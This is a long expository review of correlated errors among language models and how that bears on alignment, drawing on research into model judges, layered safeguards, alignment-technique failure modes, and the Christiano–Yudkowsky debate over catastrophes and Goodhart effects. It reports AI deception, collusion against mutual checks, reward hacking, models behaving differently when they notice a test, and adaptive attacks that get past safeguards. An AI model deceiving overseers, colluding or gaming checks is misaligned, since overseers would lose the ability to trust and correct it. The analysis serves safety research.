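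Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means exactly proportional.

### Why a model judge passes errors it shares

Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers. Suppose a judge has no answer key, so it works out each answer itself and accepts whatever matches. The judge is right on 80% of questions. The model it marks is right on 60% and wrong on every question the judge gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge accepts wrong answers to 12% of all questions and scores the model at 72%.

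A judge also underrates models better than itself. If a model is right on 95% of questions, and the judge is also wrong on the other 5%, the model scores only 83%, because the judge rejects correct answers that differ from its own. On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

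Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a statistic called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.65. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

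Nine judges then marked free-text answers without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models' mistakes were more alike. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend.

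### Newer models and judgements of safety

If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. Even when all nine gave the same verdict, they were wrong in 29 of 319 cases.

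More recent models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On general comparisons, each model was right about 92% of the time, and the error correlation was 0.56. On comparisons from a safety data set, average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote of the three was right on only 68% of these, which is worse than the average model.

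Faulty labels could account for much of the first correlation. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that chooses correctly appears to make the same error. Suppose judges err independently on 4% of comparisons and 4% of the labels are wrong. Each judge then appears to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on weaker judges, whose frequent mistakes would mask the effect.

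In the safety comparisons, models that seem to share an error may instead be applying a shared standard that differs from the human raters'. But models do not all have the same standard. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges often gave contrasting verdicts on the same content.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, studied models' behavior rather than their judgments. They gave 6,000 prompts, about half of them malicious, to seven fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. Harmful responses came from at least one model on 509 prompts, but from all seven on only 18.

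If the seven models had failed independently, almost certainly no prompt would have defeated them all. The three models from Google's Gemma family failed together on at least 61 prompts. We would expect about four if their failures had been independent and confined to the malicious prompts. A safeguard from another family would still have helped, because most prompts that defeated one model did not defeat them all.

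### Whether tempting wrong answers explain the agreement

Two models can make the same mistake without having shared any training, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. For example, someone who does not know the capital of Australia is more likely to guess Sydney than Perth. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, so it does not account for this difference.

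The effect could be large. Suppose one wrong option on every HELM question attracted three-quarters of the wrong answers and the other two attracted an eighth each. Two unrelated models would then match with probability

0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² ≈ 0.59,

almost exactly what Kim and colleagues observed. Real questions are unlikely to be so lopsided throughout, but 0.33 is clearly too low a baseline.

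Some wrong options attract more answers than others. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) gave 17 models questions with one wrong option written by an expert and two written by a Qwen model. The expert's option drew 22% of the wrong answers, compared with the third expected from an even split, and the figure was nearly the same for Qwen models as for others. People share some of these preferences, even though they have no training in common with the models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found a correlation of 0.315 between the wrong options that models and human test-takers chose. This correlation is modest, so models may also share preferences that people lack.

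Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, addressed the objection more directly. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincided, and subtracted that from the pair's agreement. They also measured how differently the two models wrote, by testing how well a compression program could shorten their texts together. Pairs that wrote more differently still shared fewer wrong answers, though the association was weak. Tempting options therefore do not explain all shared errors, and they cannot easily explain why models from the same company agree more. They could explain much of the effect of accuracy, since accurate models may mostly miss the questions with a very tempting wrong answer.

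Open-ended questions avoid the problem of tempting options, but correct answers to them can be marked wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. The best models now solve far harder problems, so some of the 17 may be due to mistakes in the answer key or the automatic marking. Chen had already replaced one automatic marker that misread long answers.

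When a second model is used to catch the first model's mistakes, a mistake they share gets through whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Training the models differently could reduce the errors that come from shared training, but a question that misleads almost everyone would probably still mislead the models.

### What a second model catches

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. Littlewood and Miller's formula applies to such pairs. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the covariance is ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). With error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, both models accept about 2.5% of false claims, five times the product of their error rates.

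Choosing the second model from another family helped little. Across 15 open-weight models, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the share rose slightly. On average, the second model exposed about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors. A checker's accuracy therefore matters as well as who made it.

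If a coding agent made one false report in every 100 tasks and a reviewer caught two-fifths of them, a false report would get through about once in 170 tasks. That catch rate may not apply to code review, where a reviewer can rerun tests. Anthropic found that a model's failures become less consistent between attempts as it reasons for longer or takes more actions, so copies of a model might share fewer errors on long tasks than on short questions.

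Adding voters has limited value too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not show which one. Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models for their diversity and reduced wrong majority answers from 12.7 to 11.4 per hundred questions.

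Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about both a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. With an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers, depending on the data set. It cannot detect errors when the models' answers to the two claims are consistent but wrong.

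### When many employers use similar models

Shared errors also matter when models that never check one another make decisions about the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.4 million job applicants whom one vendor's algorithms had screened for 156 employers. The algorithms scored applicants on how they played online games and were not language models. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would have produced. Yet in a simulation where everyone applied for every position, every applicant got a recommendation from at least one algorithm.

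Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with language models. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Some of these exclusions may have been correct, because the applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

A shared algorithm may change who is left without a job more than how many people are. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that once one employer hires the top candidate, the next employer moves down the list. But for the person left out, repeated rejection is much worse than one rejection, and an employer that sees only its own decision cannot tell that other employers have rejected the same person.

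### Why shared mistakes are not yet shared alignment flaws

The leaderboard results do not show that models share alignment flaws. Two models that both give Sydney as the capital of Australia may still try to do what their users want, and models that share no factual errors may both pursue something their designers never intended. The harmful responses studied by Mishra and colleagues come closer to showing shared alignment flaws, but a model may help with a malicious request because it fails to recognise the malice.

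A low error correlation would not show that two models can safely check each other, because a model capable of strategic deception could answer every factual question correctly and still let a false report through on purpose.

Mistakes shared by model judges could nevertheless help create shared flaws in other models, because developers also use judges to decide which answers to reward in training. If every judge mistakes a confident report for a careful one, the training rewards confidence. A panel of judges would not reveal the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that an error common to all the judges changes their average score without making them disagree. Different models trained with such judges could then all learn to overstate their work.

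## An analysis of which alignment techniques fail together

A developer worried about biased judges could train a model with several techniques, hoping that one corrects the flaws another leaves. This works only if the techniques don't all fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares seven alignment techniques by the conditions that could make each one fail.

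Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all say they intend to use defence in depth. Yet Dung told Foom, a science journalism website, that hardly anyone had thought systematically about what this means for AI.

### Seven techniques and seven conditions

The techniques are:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following principles that people have written.
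- **Weak-to-strong training:** a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect judgements, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find patterns in a model's internal activity that match concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
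- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weak AIs can do, trains a stronger AI on the combined work, and repeats the process.

Dung and Mai use "failure mode" differently from engineers, for a condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They consider seven:

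- **Safety tax:** the technique costs so much money or performance that developers won't use it.
- **Capability jump:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the checks they are supposed to perform on each other.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.
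- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model applies what it learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, "Yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique, and a question mark means that Dung and Mai were unsure.

| | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
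|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

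### Why the cheapest techniques share their weaknesses

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows. Human feedback differs only in that it involves no second AI for the model to collude with. All three techniques start with a model that has learned most of its abilities by predicting text, then adjust its behaviour using judgements from humans or another AI. If the model has learned to deceive before this adjustment begins, it could earn good ratings during training and behave differently afterwards. If the judges can't tell good answers from bad ones, all three will reward bad answers.

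These techniques are easy to adopt because they fit the way companies already train models. They are also easy to combine, so a developer who wants several layers of protection is likely to choose the ones with the most weaknesses in common. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is highly risky.

The near-identical rows may exaggerate the overlap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, warns against treating feedback methods as interchangeable, because they differ in their objectives, data and implementation. Some evidence also suggests that people and AI models make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The errors of human panels and AI models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for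 two models from different companies. On 12.7% of the questions, the panel was right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was wrong.

A developer might therefore gain more from combining human and AI feedback than the table suggests. But this advantage may shrink if the human raters use AI. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time, compared with only 20.6% for panels shown a list of Sonnet's suggested answers. We would expect this difference if people tend to adopt a model's mistakes, but the comparison does not establish that the suggestions caused it.

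Developers may also be able to change the model before they give it any feedback. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the material a model first learns from. This complemented later training and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities, so its safety tax seems low. Dung and Mai did not include this technique, and it is not yet known whether it would fail under the same conditions as the other low-tax techniques.

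### Debate combined with representation engineering

According to the table, debate withstands early deception, while representation engineering withstands capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation. Only bad generalisation could defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore see a large opportunity in combining the two techniques, if they are compatible. The techniques may not be, because debate assumes that a model learns its abilities and alignment together, whereas developers apply representation engineering to a model that already has its abilities.

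Even if the techniques are compatible, the pair provides little redundancy. Under each of those five conditions, one technique may fail and leave the other without a backup. Several conditions could also occur at once. Models that deceive their developers seem more likely than others to collude. If models did both, deception could defeat representation engineering while collusion defeated debate, so the pair would fail together even though neither condition alone defeats both techniques.

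The claim that debate withstands deception is also open to doubt. It rests on a proof that honest debaters can win under idealised assumptions, and Dung and Mai say only that debate can uncover deception "if successful". They accept that good enough feedback might also prevent deception in weak-to-strong training, yet mark that technique as vulnerable. They also doubt that people could judge a debate between far more capable systems, just as a gorilla could not judge a debate between people.

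Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general-purpose model trained with debate when they wrote. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has since combined debate with AI feedback. It found that this reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting weaknesses in the grading, but left the effect on deception to future work.

Dung and Mai classify representation engineering as vulnerable to early deception because an already deceptive model might be able to trick it. The evidence is mixed on the related practice of detecting deception from a model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites several comparisons in which such detectors did at least as well as monitors that see only a model's outputs, and another in which they did not help an AI agent audit models for flaws. Its own detectors worked well in a test where earlier ones had failed.

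### How alignment training generalises

Bad generalisation could cause every technique to fail except Scientist AI, which does not rely on alignment training. For example, a model rewarded for honesty might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training. Using representation engineering during training could make the problem worse, because the model might learn to hide its deception instead of giving it up.

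How well alignment training generalises seems to depend on how developers do it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. For all ten, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

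A plain "Yes" in the table cannot show this difference. These results provide little evidence about strategic deception because the deception tests measured whether a model would state something it knew to be false under pressure, not whether it would behave well only until its developers stopped testing it.

### Where the text and the table disagree

The table does not always match the arguments behind it:

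- **Iterated amplification:** the text says that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to deception and collusion. The table says that neither could defeat the technique.
- **Scientist AI:** the text concludes that a capability jump is a failure mode, partly because a highly capable chatbot could manipulate people even if it had no goals at first. The table has a question mark.
- **Representation engineering:** the discussion treats this technique as safe from bad generalisation. The table and the argument for that entry both say it is vulnerable.

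The published version fixes none of these, since it has the same entries and arguments as the October 2025 preprint. The conference's online record changes "Safety Mechanisms" to "Alignment Mechanisms" in the subtitle, but the paper keeps the old wording.

The disagreements affect the recommendations. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these techniques have the fewest failure modes. If we follow the text, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and Scientist AI has two instead of one. Representation engineering has two either way, and a much lower safety tax.

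### Why a shared condition is not a correlation

The 49 entries are the judgements of two researchers and are not based on experiments. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and expect to revise it. Even if every entry were right, we could not learn from the table how often techniques fail together.

Suppose two techniques share a condition that holds one time in ten, and that their failures are otherwise independent. In one case, each technique fails 20% of the time when the condition holds and 10% of the time when it doesn't. In another, each fails 92% of the time when the condition holds and 2% when it doesn't. Each technique fails 11% of the time overall in both cases, but the chance that both fail is very different:

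0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.013

0.1 × 0.92² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.085.

The first figure is barely above the product rule's prediction of 0.012, while the second is seven times that prediction. Both techniques would get a "Yes" in either case.

If a condition is certain to defeat every technique, adding more techniques with the same weakness hardly helps, as with the shared causes of failure in the beta-factor model. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered safeguards, concludes that developers would have to make the shared condition less likely, for example by using different suppliers and training data for different layers.

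Counting the entries also treats every condition as equally likely and equally severe. Hard evaluation might lead to mediocre answers that users gradually notice. Early deception could convince developers that a dangerous model was safe, so it could matter more than all the other conditions together. The safety tax differs from both because it stops developers from using a technique at all.

### Measuring joint failures

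To replace the table with estimates, researchers would have to apply each technique to copies of the same flawed models and record which flaws survived. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with implanted flaws of 14 kinds, which the models do not disclose when asked. It compares tools for finding flaws, so researchers could use it to count how often two tools miss the same flaw. Comparing training techniques would take much more work, because researchers would have to retrain every model with every technique. They would also need to know how likely each condition is, and nobody can yet sample the future models in which early deception might occur.

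Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other safeguards that limit the damage from an imperfectly aligned model. These safeguards are easier to test together, and two later studies did so.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. One filter used 174 fixed rules, and four were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that the filters should have blocked, two of the judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of these judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

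Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' typical miss rate. For the two judges, this gives

ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3.

The rules and a judge together gave about as much protection as two independent layers would. This supports the idea that safeguards with different mechanisms share fewer failures, though there were too few joint misses to establish independence. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an area they had not been written for, and a safeguard that weak adds little protection even if it is independent. No one adapted the actions to get past the safeguards, as an attacker or a deceptive model might.

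Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used adaptive attacks to test seven safeguards meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. They recorded which requests an attacker could get past each safeguard by tailoring the wording to it. Among the six safeguards other than the strongest, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests were easier to get the model to answer than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the association between safeguards, so most of that association probably did not come from weaknesses in the safeguards themselves.

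These correlations also don't predict how well the safeguards work together, because an attacker who needs different wordings for two safeguards may not find a single wording that defeats both. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combinations directly, more attacks succeeded than they had estimated from testing each safeguard alone, in every case where the data were good enough to compare. A developer who combined debate with representation engineering would also have to test them together, since separate tests could make the pair look safer than it is.

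## Arguments over whether small alignment flaws can be tolerated

Attacking several safeguards at once shows how often harm gets through, but developers still have to decide how often is acceptable. They may be able to tolerate many failures if each does little damage and they can retrain the model afterwards, but not if a single failure could be irreversible. Researchers have argued since at least 2015 about which case describes alignment flaws.

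### Low stakes and catastrophes

Paul Christiano, who led early work on training AI from human feedback, divides alignment into two problems. The first is alignment in low-stakes situations, which he defines in *low stakes alignment* as those where we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The second problem is avoiding catastrophes, of which even one is too many. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

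When the stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee every tricky situation. The system may do badly when something new comes up, but they can train it on what happened. Christiano's target is to keep the total loss from this learning within

O(ρ*k*√*T*),

where *T* is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and *k* is how many decisions pass before retraining takes effect. The O means "up to a constant factor". Suppose that factor is 1, the worst decision costs $1 and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the loss is at most $100,000, or 10 cents each. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most 1 cent each.

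The product ρ*k* is the damage the system could do before retraining corrects its behavior. The bound is useless if that damage could include the loss of everything we value. The mathematics covers only a simpler class of learning problems than neural networks, although Christiano expects networks to behave similarly. It also assumes that developers can score every decision correctly, which he regards as the main unsolved part.

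Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps, and points out that things could still go wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people understood none of the steps. More than a third of the coding-agent reports that Yang, He and colleagues examined contained a false or unsupported claim, so one commenter on Christiano's essay seems premature in declaring the low-stakes problem solved for practical purposes.

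### Searching for catastrophes in advance

In 2016, Christiano proposed a formal model of how an AI could learn to avoid catastrophes. The AI goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a *transcript* of what the AI observed and did. During training, developers can show any transcript, even an invented one, to an *oracle* that judges whether it is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle could be a human analyst. A powerful system's harmful actions might look innocent to a person, so Christiano suggests using a team of people and AI as the oracle. During live use, there is no time to consult the oracle.

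The model measures the probability of a catastrophe and, separately, the total reward if there is none. Good service therefore can't make up for a catastrophe, whereas in a risk priority number, easy detection can offset the severity of a death.

With unlimited access to the oracle, developers could follow a simple procedure:

1. Run the AI in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
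2. If the oracle finds a catastrophic one, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the AI and go back to step 1.
3. If the oracle finds none, let the AI act in the real world.

The search in step 1 grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If the AI could observe any of ten things at each step, 100 steps could unfold in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Training a second AI to provoke catastrophes, and stopping when it repeatedly fails, takes less computation. But the second AI may miss catastrophes that are possible.

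Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried a version of this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model continued stories, and a filter had to block any sentence that introduced a new injury. People wrote examples to fool the filter, another model rephrased them, and the researchers retrained the filter on its mistakes. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were a little disappointing. The filter got better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, but it was no more reliable on ordinary text, and other attacks probably still worked. The models were far weaker than today's, though stronger models would have more ways to fail.

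Developers could search for dangerous inputs more efficiently if they could roughly guess which inputs are dangerous. *Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, shows that the number of examples needed can depend on how good this guess is rather than on how small a risk developers will accept. This requires that the guess give reasonable weight to every kind of dangerous input and that the AI be unable to escape its training simulation.

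Christiano's model also assumes that some way of behaving never leads to catastrophe in any situation. That assumption may be false if the oracle judges outcomes alone. For example, a pedestrian could step out so late that no driver, human or AI, could stop. Christiano's definition partly deals with this by having the oracle mark a transcript only if the AI made a catastrophically bad decision in a plausible situation. But the oracle then has to judge decisions as well as outcomes, which is harder.

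### When a limit on mistakes is worth having

Theorists can sometimes prove that a learner will make no more than a certain number of mistakes. Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* (2016) explains why such a guarantee can still allow many bad decisions. If people check a random 1% of decisions, the AI makes about 100 bad decisions for each one that somebody corrects, so a guarantee of at most ten mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions. That may be tolerable if each one wastes a minute of someone's time, about 17 hours in total, but not if each could kill a patient.

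One mistake can also spoil a whole chain of reasoning. Suppose a person asks an AI whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the person asks the same question about each half of the range and sees whether the answers are consistent. The person then picks a half at random and repeats the process until only one number is left, which is easy to check by hand. If the AI's only error is to think that 1 is prime, its final answer is wrong but all its answers are consistent. The person has a 1-in-8,000 chance of ending up at the number 1. The error would be trivial to correct, but on average it would spoil about 8,000 answers before anyone found it.

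Christiano had himself proposed a training method with this weakness, and concluded that it was "completely unsatisfactory". He wanted methods that could withstand a few errors at the worst possible moments. One reason was that training might select a model that performs well only to be selected, then behaves differently once the stakes are high.

### The O-ring argument

In a debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that succeeding on the first try at building a smarter-than-human AI that doesn't kill people was at least as hard as building a space shuttle, which a single O-ring at the wrong temperature could destroy. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after an O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster rocket, stiffened in the cold and failed. Yudkowsky thought that any system for preventing such accidents in AI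 would also have to avoid catastrophic failure. He suspected that Christiano did not feel as strongly that "if you tolerate enough minor-seeming structural problems it adds up to automatic death".

This was only Yudkowsky's guess at Christiano's view, and he warned that it might be a strawman. The guess seems at least partly wrong, because the mistake about the number 1, in an essay Christiano last edited six weeks later, is much like an O-ring failure.

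Yudkowsky argued that large forces can turn one small flaw into a disaster, as they did with Challenger, and that small flaws can also accumulate. To illustrate accumulation, he described an AI that predicts what its operator would say instead of asking. If the operator would raise a vital objection about once in 100 rounds, "no objection" is the best prediction for any one round, but an AI that predicted it every time would miss the objection. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would realise, by the last round, that the objection was overdue. He thought an AI with an incomplete understanding of people might not realise this, and that a gradual decline over a million rounds might have no such last round.

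The shuttle analogy applies to flaws that a powerful system puts under great strain. It does not imply that every small flaw is dangerous, since a shuttle also has parts that can break without hurting anyone. A misleading sentence in a report on a hobby website, for example, is under very little strain.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both now consider the danger high. In 2019, Christiano said he was more optimistic than MIRI's researchers, partly because he saw several "saving throws", or further chances to avoid disaster (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*). In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even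 odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that superintelligence would very probably pursue the wrong goals and that this would be lethal.

The remaining disagreement seems to be mainly about how much ordinary repair can achieve before then. Repair depends on seeing the failures, and Christiano also said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

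### Objectives that leave something out

The O-ring argument raises the question of whether a small error in an AI's objective stays small when the AI pursues that objective very hard. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this mathematically for objectives that omit some of what people care about. In its example, a company wants its recommendation system to produce ad revenue, good engagement, varied content and a healthy community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. The company can't easily measure variety or community health, so it tells the system to maximise only ad revenue and engagement.

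The table shows how this could unfold if the system starts with plenty of variety and a healthy community. The starting values are made up, and no value can fall below zero.

| | Start | Later | Later still | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Good engagement | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Varied content | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Community health | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **What the system maximises** | 2 | 10 | 14 | 14.1 |
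| **Total value** | 16 | 20 | 16 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective works well at first, when the system gives up a little variety for a lot of revenue. Later the trade becomes a bad one, but the system keeps making it because its own score is still rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be far worse than in this table. If the omitted features can fall low enough, a system that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push people's welfare below any given level. This result requires that the features compete for limited resources, and that no gain in some features can make up for an unlimited loss in others. It would not hold if enough ad revenue could fully compensate people for a ruined community.

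They also proved that two remedies work in their model. The system can leave the omitted features untouched, though designers would somehow have to protect features they had not listed. Or people can update the objective regularly, so it always covers what matters most at the time. In the table, the company would step in at a total value of 20. Regular updates work only if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not stop them from changing the objective. Christiano's low-stakes setting has much the same requirements, and strategic deception would violate them.

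Even an objective that leaves nothing out can go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which an AI becomes severely misaligned because it slightly confuses what people want as an end with what they want as a means to something else.

### Why the size of rare errors matters

Developers who train a model on human ratings usually build a *reward model*, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Its score is the answer's true quality plus some error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the outcome of optimizing for high scores depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Light-tailed* errors are distributed like people's heights, where nobody is ten times taller than average, and *heavy-tailed* errors like people's wealth, where a few people are thousands of times richer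 than average. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*.

Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the light-tailed case, the error follows the same curve. In the heavy-tailed case, the error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger *x* with probability 1/*x*³. The table gives the average true quality of answers that score above a threshold.

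| Minimum score | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

When errors are light-tailed, about half of a high score is real quality, so being more selective always helps. But if they are heavy-tailed, a score of 100 almost always comes from one enormous error, and the answer is hardly better than a random one. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use "catastrophic" to mean that optimisation achieves nothing, which is much milder than a catastrophe in the engineering sense.

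Developers often try to limit the effect of errors in the reward by penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when those errors are heavy-tailed. If the reward for one answer in a million is overstated by a million, the model's average reward rises by about 1, even though the model behaves almost exactly as before. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them.

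Capping the reward removes the extreme scores, but it can create a new flaw. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous. Another option is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that this avoids the severe form of the problem for certain heavy-tailed rewards.

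Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, but they could not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and later reward models might differ. Their favourable result for light tails also assumes that the error is independent of true quality, which they say seems false in practice.

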